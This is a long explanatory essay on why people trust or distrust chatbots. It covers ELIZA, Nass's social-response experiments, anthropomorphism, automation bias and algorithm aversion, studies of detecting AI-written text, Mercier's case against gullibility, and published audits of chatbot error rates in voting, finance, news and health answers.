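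Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. According to Weizenbaum, ELIZA's users likewise supplied the knowledge and purpose that would make its replies sensible, then credited the program with both. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room.

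Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for users reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose a related term, "linguistic pareidolia", for perceiving a mind behind coherent and responsive language, much as people see faces in clouds. They think this may happen even when people know they are talking to a computer, and the secretary's request is consistent with that.

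Weizenbaum worried that people who credit a program with understanding might go on to credit it with sound judgement. ELIZA couldn't show whether they do, because it made almost no factual claims for its users to accept or reject. Their reactions are good evidence that people will confide in a program, but not that they will believe what it tells them about, say, a drug dose. The impression of talking to someone was also weak with ELIZA. Freire and colleagues discuss an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but survives with a modern language model. Freire and colleagues answer that an impression can last longer without being any better founded.

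### Social responses to computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University studied such reactions in the laboratory. Reeves and Nass (1996) concluded that people's dealings with computers and television are "fundamentally social and natural", like those in real life. In a 1994 experiment, a computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and displayed messages praising its own teaching. The students then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when that interviewer is the one asking, and the students treated the computer the same way, giving it an average score of 5.6 when they answered on the same machine and 4.5 when they answered on the other.

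Other experiments dealt more directly with whom people believe. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) describes how Nass and colleagues gave computers a male or a female voice. Users thought the female-voiced computer knew more about love and relationships and the male-voiced one knew more about technical subjects. They were judging competence by the gender of the voice, a doubtful cue even in people. It is worthless in a computer because the recorded voice has no effect on what the computer knows.

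Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, attribute these responses to habit. People have practised social rules so often that a few cues can make them follow the rules without considering whether they apply. Nass and Moon don't claim that people believe computers are human. The participants used computers every day, and when asked, people denied that they would behave socially towards one. Explaining how chatbots work might correct a false belief, but a reader could fully understand the explanation and keep the habit.

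The politeness result has not held up. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), which tests Nass's "computers are social actors" theory, Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 participants, up from about 20 in the original comparison, and found an average score of 5.7 on both machines. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them. In the early 1990s the participants used computers for email and word processing, and a computer that praised itself was a novelty.

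Heyselaar also raises another possible reading: people today may assume that all computers share their data, and so may have been polite on both computers. The scores are compatible with this, since both are close to the 5.6 that the original students gave on the computer they were rating. But students thirty years apart may use a rating scale differently.

Even when the theory was most popular, it had trouble explaining experiments that directly compared how people treat computers and other people. In *Media inequality in conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had participants hold a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies, but told some of them that a person in the next room was writing. Participants who believed this showed many more of the behaviours that build a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) likewise found that participants made more effort to engage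 or appease an interviewer labelled human than one labelled computer. These experiments rule out the strong claim that people treat computers just like people, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that people apply some social rules to computers, though fewer than they apply to one another.

People may apply more of those rules to chatbots than to desktop computers. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that Nass's theory should still apply to chatbots because they are new and give richer social cues. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-repeat of an earlier experiment, gives this some support. Conversational wording still increased people's sense that they were dealing with someone, though the effects were generally smaller than before. Habits may also be changing. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine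 trust* describes a revised theory in which regular users gradually develop separate scripts for machines and stop borrowing the ones they use with people.

### Seeing a mind

Reeves and Nass held that everyone responds socially to media, which makes it hard to explain why some people do so more than others. In 2007 Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published a theory of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that isn't human, that does predict differences. They proposed three causes:

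- **Available knowledge.** People know what it is like to be human. They start from that when something behaves like a person, and correct the picture only if they know how the thing really works.
- **The wish to understand and predict.** A driver who decides that the car is in a bad mood has at least a familiar explanation for why it won't start.
- **The need for company.** Lonely people are readier to find a companion in a pet or a gadget.

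All three apply to chatbots, which converse, are hard to predict, and are available at any hour. On this theory, people are most likely to see a chatbot as a person if they know little about language models, badly need to make sense of what it does, or are lonely. Many people are in the first group. In a survey of German adults, *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* found that almost half wrongly thought the quality of AI-written text depends only on the training data. About as many believed that language models have learned to understand language as humans do, which the survey also counted as a misconception.

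People can also attribute one kind of mind to something without attributing another. Also in 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked about 2,000 people to compare characters including a baby, a frog, a robot and God on 18 mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions. "Experience" is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear or pleasure, and "agency" is the capacity to think, plan, remember and control oneself. Participants rated a baby high on experience and low on agency, and God the reverse.

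Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, found that 529 people rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, though not above adults. For experience, they rated it below everything except robots. Reading a news story that described language models in human rather than computational terms did not change these ratings. However, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the way the models are introduced does affect such judgments. Perhaps people skim over a journalist's metaphor but take the word "companion" as a sign of what sort of relationship to expect.

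### From a mind to a believable answer

People who see a mind in a chatbot need a further inference before they have a reason to believe it. They make the same inference about one another, that a speaker is worth believing if they understand the subject, mean well, and have something to lose by being wrong. Sperber and colleagues describe the first two conditions as competence and benevolence. The third helps explain why a speaker would keep meeting the first two, since someone whose reputation or job is at stake has a reason to check before speaking.

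Someone who responds to a chatbot as a person may credit it with understanding, goodwill and regret for its mistakes all together. A tenant may think it understands the law because it explains a clause in their agreement clearly, that it is on their side because it sounds sympathetic about the landlord, and that it minds having made a mistake because it apologises when they point one out.

Readers are often right to infer that a current model is competent, but its apology deserves much less weight. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose can lose a licence, and so has a reason to check the dose. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose, its developer may lose customers or a lawsuit, but that risk doesn't make the chatbot check that answer more carefully than its previous one.

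Of the three conditions, understanding is part of agency, while caring about the listener and dreading embarrassment seem to require experience as well. So if people trust chatbots for the reasons they trust one another, attributing feelings to a chatbot should make them more inclined to take its advice.

This account is incomplete because people distrust plenty of other people. A reader who takes a chatbot for a person might distrust it as they would a salesman. Someone may also thank a chatbot warmly and then look the answer up. Evidence that people are polite to machines therefore supports the account only if there is also evidence that people believe what the machines tell them.

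### Trusting a machine because it is a machine

The rival account begins with automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with the aid missed events it did not point out (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right (errors of commission).

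Chatbot users can make both kinds of error. They may accept a wrong dose, or never ask about a dangerous combination of drugs because the answer didn't mention it. The term "automation bias" describes this behavior but doesn't explain it. People may think the machine knows better, or they may be saving themselves work, which can be sensible when the aid is nearly always right.

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, uses the term "machine heuristic" for rules of thumb that people apply once they notice that a source is a machine. In the positive form, people assume that machines are accurate and objective, with no moods or interests of their own. In a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, people used an online chat to arrange travel with either a machine or a human agent. Those who believed strongly in the reliability of machines were more willing to give the machine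 their credit card number. In the negative form, people assume that machines lack intuition and judgement, and so do badly at tasks that require a feel for the circumstances. The same person can hold both beliefs, trusting a computer to add up a restaurant bill but not to decide whether the waiter deserves a tip.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether people favor human or algorithmic judgment. *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) reviews many in which people preferred a human's forecast or diagnosis to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm was more accurate. It also cites work by Jennifer Logg and colleagues in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person.

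German researchers tested the positive form on a chatbot in early 2024. They showed 1,059 adults the same facts about nanoparticles in sunscreen, from either a chatbot or a scientist, and expected the chatbot to seem more objective. But participants found the scientist more objective, and also more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale). A professor is a demanding comparison, however. Many people who turn to a chatbot would otherwise ask a friend or an anonymous forum, and the chatbot might compare better with those.

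*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* also reports an experiment in which 1,641 people read short pieces of news, health information, travel writing or humour. Humans wrote all the pieces, but labels attributed each one to a human, a human with AI assistance or an AI. Participants who saw an AI label thought the creator less qualified and were less satisfied, but they did not find the piece itself less trustworthy, less original or less well presented. If beliefs about the source determined belief in the text, ratings of trustworthiness should have changed too. The result fits better with the view that readers respond to the text itself, at least when they are judging a sample rather than looking for an answer they need.

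### When the machine becomes chatty

Suppose a developer makes a chatbot more conversational, so that it uses "I", makes small jokies and asks how things went. If people trust it as they would a person, they should trust it more, whatever they ask. If they trust it as an objective machine, they should trust it less, because it now seems less like a machine and more like something with moods and opinions. If they had distrusted it because they think machines lack judgement, they should trust it more, because it now seems less rigid. In the last two cases, the effect should also depend on the question.

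| What people think of the chatbot | Trust in its answer to "What is 15% of 240?" | Trust in its answer to "Should I take this job?" |
|---|---|---|
| It is like a person | Rises | Rises |
| Machines are objective | Falls | Changes little |
| Machines lack judgement | Changes little | Rises |

A rise in trust therefore doesn't show that people have started to treat the chatbot as a person. In the Penn State experiment, the conversational style weakened the belief that machines lack intuition (the bottom row of the table). Arithmetic would be a better test because the two accounts predict opposite changes there.

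In the German experiment, some participants saw the sunscreen information appear bit by bit, as in a live chat, and others saw it all at once under headings. The live version seemed more objective, by a similar amount for the chatbot and the scientist, although the researchers had expected it to seem less so. This is weak evidence against the middle row, because text that appears gradually is only very mildly chatty.

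### Rules for spotting a machine's writing

The readers discussed so far knew, or thought they knew, what kind of source they were reading. In email, reviews and online profiles, readers often have to work this out from the text, and the rules they use reveal what they expect a machine to sound like. The best-known study is *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023). They collected profiles that people had written for Airbnb, a dating site and a site for freelance workers, and trained language models to write similar ones. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read profiles and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one.

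In the three main experiments, half the profiles came from an AI, and participants identified the source correctly between 50% and 52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy or telling them after each profile whether they had been right didn't help.

But the readers agreed with one another more often than they would have by chance, so they must have shared some rules. Jakesch and colleagues identified these rules by measuring features of the profiles and checking which ones went with a verdict of "AI". They also checked which features went with actual AI authorship.

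| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers judged it AI-written | Odds that an AI had written it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words | 3% higher | 22% lower |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | 5% lower | 13% higher |
| First-person pronouns | 8% lower | no clear difference |
| Words about family | 9% lower | no clear difference |

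Readers were right to suspect repetition, but they gave it too little weight. Words about family didn't help identify the source, and contractions indicated the opposite of what readers assumed. In a 2022 working paper on the same experiments, Jakesch and colleagues estimated that participants who agreed with each other this much would have scored 62% to 66% if their shared cues had been valid.

To exploit the readers' rules, the researchers trained software to predict which profiles people would take for human, then used it to select AI-written profiles on that basis. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

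The participants evidently expected a machine to be impersonal and a little clumsy. The negative machine heuristic rests on the same stereotype, so a model that writes fondly about its grandchildren doesn't trigger it. But people can take a profile for a person's work without believing what it says, and someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that a machine is writing. The study is better evidence of how outdated people's picture of machines was than of how they judge a chatbot's answers.

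The models were also GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now very old, and people in later studies have been both better and worse at detecting models. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 raters mostly couldn't tell a model's decisions in simple economic games from a person's. When they also saw written reasons for the decisions, they did better than chance in every game but one. *A moral Turing test* found that people could identify a model's moral judgements more often than chance even after the researchers had reworded them to seem more human. They relied partly on first-person wording, as Jakesch's participants had.

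Telling a machine from a person can be much harder in live conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then say which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a humanlike character, and ELIZA 23% of the time.

Practice seems to help, despite what Jakesch and colleagues found. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, people became more accurate when they learned after each pair of texts which one the AI had written. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) recruited five people who often used language models for writing. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. So readers can replace the old stereotype with cues that work, though these may stop working when the models change.

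### Competence or feeling?

The two accounts lead to different predictions. Reminding people that a machine wrote the answer should lower their trust if they had been responding to it as a person, and raise it if they think machines are objective. An obvious error should reduce trust more among people who trust the machine for its accuracy, because people forgive one another's slips and earlier work has found that trust in a humanlike system holds up better after a mistake. Loneliness should increase trust only if people are looking for company, since it has no obvious bearing on whether machines are accurate.

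The two accounts differ most on the effect of believing that a chatbot has feelings. On both accounts, believing that it is competent should make people more likely to take its advice. Believing that it has feelings should make them more likely still if they trust it as they would a person, but less likely if they value a machine for having no feelings.

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) tested this with 410 Americans. Participants decided which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they were told was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, no more often than the people receiving it. When it contradicted them, they switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy stayed at about 63%, because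 when two equally accurate sources disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is right about half the time.

Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and planning (average 59), and on capacities related to experience, such as fear and hope (average 12). People who rated it higher on intelligence took its advice more often, while those who rated it higher on experience took it slightly less often. Those who thought it might be conscious reported more trust in it generally, but they were no more willing to follow its advice. Studies that measure only how much people say they trust a chatbot could therefore give the wrong impression of whether they will follow its advice.

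These results favour the machine account. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional AI as volatile or biased, as someone who values machines for their objectivity would. But the study measured people's beliefs without changing them, so something else about the participants could explain both the beliefs and the switching. The link with intelligence is also less informative than it looks, because anyone who expects good answers from ChatGPT will probably call it intelligent, whatever they take it to be. Perceived intelligence was unrelated to how accurate the advice had been, although the task gave participants little chance to learn how accurate it was.

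The choice of questions may have mattered most, since people don't need sympathy from a source to learn a fact such as whether Colombia has more people than Germany. Colombatto and colleagues think a capacity for emotion could matter more when people ask about their relationships or their mental health. Someone who trusts a chatbot as a friend would also be most likely to follow its advice on those subjects.

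## The view that people's caution mostly works

The people who took population advice from what they thought was ChatGPT did no worse for it, because the advice was about as accurate as their own guesses. Some researchers think most trust is similarly harmless. They accept that chatbots sometimes fool people, but they think people generally handle what others tell them sensibly, and that much apparent gullibility is a reasonable way to save effort.

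### The case against gullibility

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors on *Epistemic Vigilance*, gives the fullest statement of this view in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are good at deciding whom to believe, and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether they come from preachers, politicians or advertisers.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier argues that humans started out closed to information and gradually became more open to it. Many people imagine the reverse, an arms race in which gullible humans grew warier as liars grew more skilful. If you point to show a chimpanzee where something is, it will usually ignore you, because chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another. If our ancestors were similar, they could safely accept more information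 only as they got better at checking it. It would follow that people tend to stick with what they already believe when their checks give them no reason to trust a message.

Mercier's historical evidence fits this view. Nazi propaganda did not win over most people, according to Harkness's (2020) review of the book for UnHerd. Mercier adds that the German government realised Germans no longer believed its propaganda and settled for trying to discredit the BBC. Rumours about vaccines also seem to matter less than people assume. Opponents have blamed vaccines for autism and sterility, and once said that smallpox inoculation would turn you into a cow. The stories vary by place, but a few percent of people firmly oppose vaccination almost everywhere. Mercier infers that people first feel uneasy, because injecting a healthy baby with something related to a disease sounds like a bad idea, and then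 pick up whichever story is going around.

The failure of propaganda shows that people are hard to persuade, but not that they judge well, since someone who ignored every message would resist propaganda but learn nothing. So Mercier also needs evidence that people change their minds when they should, and there is some. When experimenters give people a trick puzzle and then a good argument for the right answer, many drop a wrong answer they had felt sure of. Mercier knows of only two documented cases in which good evidence moved people's views in the wrong direction, against dozens or perhaps hundreds of experiments in which it moved them in the right direction, though often not far enough. Harkness also describes work by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi, who found that the most trusting participants were the best at telling whom to trust, perhaps because they had learned from trusting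 people and sometimes regretting it.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that writers have greatly exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts Mercier's further claim that deception is rare and seldom works. That doubt seems fair, especially given the experiment in which a language model argued people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. Propaganda is also a poor model for a chatbot's answer, because it is usually aimed at people who already have an opinion or an interest, whereas somebody who asks a chatbot for the voter registration deadline has no opinion about the date.

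Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. People act on intuitive beliefs, which come from seeing something or from simple testimony, as when a spouse says they'll be home tonight. They can hold reflective beliefs just as firmly but do little about them. Flat-earthers, for example, mostly carry on with life as before. Some of the trust people report in surveys and experiments may likewise have little effect on what they do. But a language model's answer about a deadline is much more like the spouse's message, and a user who accepts it will probably act on it.

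### Rejecting good advice from machines

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people give up too quickly on a machine that errs, which is evidence that they are not gullible about machines. In one task, participants used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off each one was. All participants then chose whether to stake their bonus on the model's forecasts or on a human's, often their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. In later work they found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

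This sort of caution can lead to worse decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satnav picks the best route on 90 trips out of 100 and a driver picks it on 80. A driver who switches the satnav off after one bad detour will miss the best route on ten more of the next hundred trips. Algorithm aversion is therefore good evidence that people don't defer blindly to machines, but it doesn't show that their caution works well. Their caution also depends on feedback, which Dietvorst's participants got after every forecast and chatbot users often don't get at all.

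People can also be cautious before they see any error. In the German sunscreen experiment, participants were asked to imagine that a friend wanted advice on buying sunscreen. They trusted the scientist more than the chatbot, and found the same information more credible when it came from the scientist (5.38 against 4.96 on a seven-point scale).

Participants saw the scientist as more objective, and this difference accounted for the whole gap in credibility and more than half of the gap in trust. But ratings of objectivity and trust were so closely correlated that participants may have been reporting one general impression twice, which would make the explanation less informative.

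The results fit Mercier's view fairly well, since participants trusted both sources to some extent and gave more weight to the one with better credentials. But the information was correct in every version, so those who rated it lower because it came from a chatbot judged it less accurately. Trusting chatbots less is still reasonable if they err more often than professors do. The experiment couldn't show whether people would have caught a mistake, because the texts contained none. Participants also only rated a text, on a subject that most of them thought unimportant. In the team's earlier study, a disclaimer hardly changed such ratings.

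Surveys also find that many people are wary of AI answers. Press Gazette reports that in the *Digital News Report 2026*, a fifth of people worldwide said they trust answers from AI chatbots, while 37% said they trust the news in general. In the UK, only 6% said they trust chatbot answers. Trust was higher, at 50%, in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), but that survey asked people who had seen AI answers in their search results.

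Many people who say they doubt the answers use them without checking. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Whether that is careless depends on what they would have gained by checking.

### What a check is worth

A check is worth making if it saves more than it costs. On average it saves

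$$p\times d\times L$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the share of errors that the check would catch, and $L$ is the cost of acting on a wrong answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, that checking catches 80% of the errors, and that an error costs 50 dollars. Each check then saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 50 = 4 dollars. If an error costs only 5 dollars, a check saves 40 cents. A reader who needs five minutes for a check and values an hour at 24 dollars spends 2 dollars' worth of time on each one. Checking is worth this reader's time only if an error costs more than 25 dollars, so it is worthwhile in the first case but not the second.

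A reader who follows this rule will still act on a wrong answer in one in ten low-stakes cases. This counts as overreliance, usually defined as following a wrong answer, even though the reader has judged the chatbot correctly and would lose money by checking. So the number of wrong answers people follow isn't enough to show that they trust chatbots too much.

The sums also show why people might check less as chatbots improve. If only 2% of answers are wrong, a 2-dollar check pays only when an error costs more than 125 dollars. Someone who checks every answer from the old chatbot misses a fifth of its errors, so 2% of the answers they act on are still wrong. Never checking the new chatbot gives the same error rate and saves the time spent checking.

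The effect of relying on a chatbot also depends on what people would use instead. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test in which NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. A person who switches from a search engine to a chatbot for such questions may rely on AI more yet believe fewer falsehoods.

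All this assumes that readers have a rough idea of $p$, so it matters how often chatbots are actually wrong.

### How often current chatbots are wrong

Recent tests give anything from a few percent to more than half, largely because the testers counted different things as failures.

| Subject | Chatbots tested | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rules, October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
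| Personal finance, September 2026 | 17 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini | Anything required missing or wrong | 57% |
| News, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Wrist injuries | ChatGPT 5.5, Copilot, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Perplexity | At least one inaccurate or misleading statement | 18% |
| Hand, foot and mouth disease, 2026 | ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Doubao, Gemini | Unsafe | 10% |

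The voting figures come from a study that NPR reported just before the midterm elections, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Some of the errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of the findings. A month earlier, a Claude model had the highest accuracy yet measured on the expert questions of AA-Omniscience. The chatbot in the voting study may have run a different model, but users have reason to be wary of trusting a chatbot on one subject because of its reputation in another.

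The finance study has the most alarming headline, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). Saturn, a firm that supplies AI to financial advisers, asked each model 121 questions five times and passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time, and the worst free one, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 18%. But more than half of the failures were incomplete answers. Without them, the overall failure rate falls from 57% to about 25%. Invented rules account for only about 3.5% of all answers. Leaving out something like a tax deadline can cost a reader money, but a reader who gets four of the five points needed is better off than one who gets a made-up rule. Saturn also has a commercial interest in the result, because its customers compete with chatbots for people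 who want financial advice.

For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) report *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news. DW reports that they found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, but many of these problems concerned sourcing, and 20% of the answers had major factual errors. On the BBC's own questions, the EBU and BBC found that the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier round.

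The health result that journalists cite most often is already dated. For an audit published in the journal BMJ Open, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 250 questions to five chatbots in February 2025. They judged half of the answers problematic, and about 20% of all answers highly problematic. The models were Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2 (Hedrih, 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*). They gave highly problematic answers to 7% of the questions with a fixed set of answers and 32% of the open questions (Eickhoff, 2026, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*).

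Results for newer models look better, but the tests are small. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, the study of wrist injuries, Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got four of 11 questions wrong, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no errors. None of the answers was harmful. Eleven questions are too few to establish that a chatbot is reliable, since one that errs a fifth of the time would still get all 11 right about once in 12 attempts. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* found one to three unsafe answers out of 20 from each of its five chatbots, too few to rank them.

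Language models' references are much less reliable than their answers. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18% and 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were fabricated, and between 10% and 58% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Readers are therefore mistaken to take a list of references as a sign of care, even with fairly recent models.

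The invented 10% is thus a reasonable guess for practical questions of this kind, and perhaps a little generous. But testers tend to choose subjects where they expect trouble, and people also ask chatbots many easy questions.

### The trouble with planted errors

Much of the evidence that chatbots mislead people comes from experiments in which the researchers planted the wrong answers, as at Radboud and Penn State. This lets them compare how people react to right and wrong answers. What it measures is how often people accept an answer that is wrong. How often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use also depends on how often it is wrong:

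$$P(\text{wrong and accepted})=P(\text{wrong})\times P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{wrong})$$

Suppose that participants accept 60% of the planted errors (another invented figure). If people accepted errors at the same rate at home, a chatbot that errs 10% of the time would mislead them with 6% of its answers, and one that errs 2% of the time would mislead them with 1.2%.

People may well behave differently at home than in experiments. In many experiments they can't look anything up and lose nothing by being wrong, which should make them more accepting than usual. But participants who meet several errors in half an hour may become suspicious, and people who know someone is studying them may read more carefully. Experiments with planted errors can't show which of these effects are stronger.

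Tests of the chatbots themselves can have a similar problem. Tiller and colleagues worded their questions to push chatbots towards bad advice, so Eickhoff thinks the error rates are probably higher than they would be with neutral wording. But Eickhoff points out that real health questions are seldom carefully worded. Someone just diagnosed with cancer may well ask which alternative clinics can cure it.

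A study published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, which Eickhoff describes, comes closer to ordinary use. On their own, the chatbots found the right answer to medical questions almost 95% of the time. People who used the same chatbots found it less than 35% of the time, no more often than people who didn't use one. Too much trust probably doesn't explain most of that gap, because people who followed such an accurate source should have done far better. Users may have left out important symptoms or failed to recognise good advice. The result suggests that gullibility isn't the main problem, but it hardly shows that people's caution works well.

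### What an average leaves out

Critics of Mercier's view can accept all of these points about averages and reply that a reader acts on a single answer, which is either right or wrong.

A reader can have the right overall level of trust in a chatbot and still make an expensive mistake on one question in five by not checking the answer. Suppose the chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong overall. It errs on 2.5% of common questions, which make up four fifths of the total, and on 40% of obscure ones. An error costs 20 dollars, while a check costs 2 dollars and catches 80% of errors. A reader who knows only the average error rate calculates that a check is worth 1.60 dollars and never makes one. But on the obscure questions a check is worth 6.40 dollars, more than three times what it costs.

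Vigilance is supposed to prevent this by making people check more carefully when something seems off, but a chatbot's errors may not seem off. According to Saturn's report, wrong answers came in the same authoritative, fluent tone as right ones, and in Tiller's audit the chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions.

Mercier himself gives the example of gazelles that leap on the spot when wild dogs approach, which shows the dogs that they are fit and would be hard to catch. The dogs can rely on this because a lame gazelle can't do it. People's habits of trust likewise developed among speakers who found it hard to talk well about things they didn't know. If Maynard is right about honest non-signals, fluency is a less reliable sign of knowledge in a chatbot, because a chatbot can also write fluently about things it doesn't know.

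In reply to worries about AI-written junk, Mercier expects people to go on judging plausible claims mainly by who passes them on, such as a good newspaper or a trusted colleague. He allows that "everything stops working" if the people who pass claims on become unreliable. But a chatbot now does part of that job when it reads the sources and gives the user a finished answer. Judging by the source helps people choose a good newspaper over a rumour, but it helps much less when the same source gives both right and wrong answers. Magnus found this when ChatGPT explained one philosophical argument well and botched a closely related one.

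Defenders of people's caution can still argue, with good reason, that readers can judge the question instead of the prose, because errors follow patterns. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found many reliable answers to its 22 questions. But chatbots sometimes gave old figures as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A user could learn to look up anything recent, local or obscure, however confident the answer sounds. In the invented example, a reader who checked only the obscure fifth of the questions would catch 64% of all the errors.

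## Does a more humanlike chatbot win more misplaced trust?

Users can choose which answers to check, but the developer decides whether those answers come from "Alex", who is cheerful and asks about your day, or from a plain box of text. Freire and colleagues distinguish this humanlike design from anthropomorphism, which is how users interpret it. They worry that anthropomorphism leads people to treat a chatbot as a friend or a trusted expert. In work done at Google Research, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues reply that humanlike design isn't risky in itself and that its effects depend on who is using it (*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2025).

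A more humanlike design causes misplaced trust only if it makes people see the chatbot as more human, this makes them trust it more, and the extra trust leads them to follow wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected. Most experiments do not test the last step.

The studies also measure different things. Many record only rated trust, which people report on a questionnaire, and those that record reliance don't always separate misplaced reliance (overreliance) from useful reliance. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and a reader accepts 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A friendlier design raises both rates to 70%. The reader now accepts eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, and is probably better off unless their own guesses are right more than 80% of the time. But if the design made the reader accept more wrong answers and no more right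 ones, it would only do harm. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to show people both right and wrong answers and record how often they accept each.

### Voices, names and manners

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,165 American adults asked a simulated language model 20 set questions about health, careers, medicines, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same answers, except that some began "Here's what I found" and others "Here's what the system found". Some people only read the answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic voice.

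The voice made the system seem more human (regression coefficient 0.36), and people who heard it rated the information as more accurate. But they didn't rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were just as likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere. If they did check as often as they said, a slightly inflated opinion of its accuracy would do them little harm.

When the system said "I", its answers about medicines seemed more accurate and less risky, but its answers about careers seemed less accurate and more risky. Saying "I" didn't make the system seem more human, and neither effect fits the simple idea that humanlike wording wins trust. The researchers speculate that "I" sounds like an expert speaking when the subject is medicines, and like someone giving an opinion when it is careers.

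This experiment also shows how correlations can wrongly seem to support those who blame anthropomorphism. The voice made participants see the system as more human but did not make them rate it as more trustworthy, even though the sample was large enough to reveal quite a small effect. Participants who saw the system as more human did rate it as more trustworthy, but perhaps this is because people who like technology tend to rate it highly on both.

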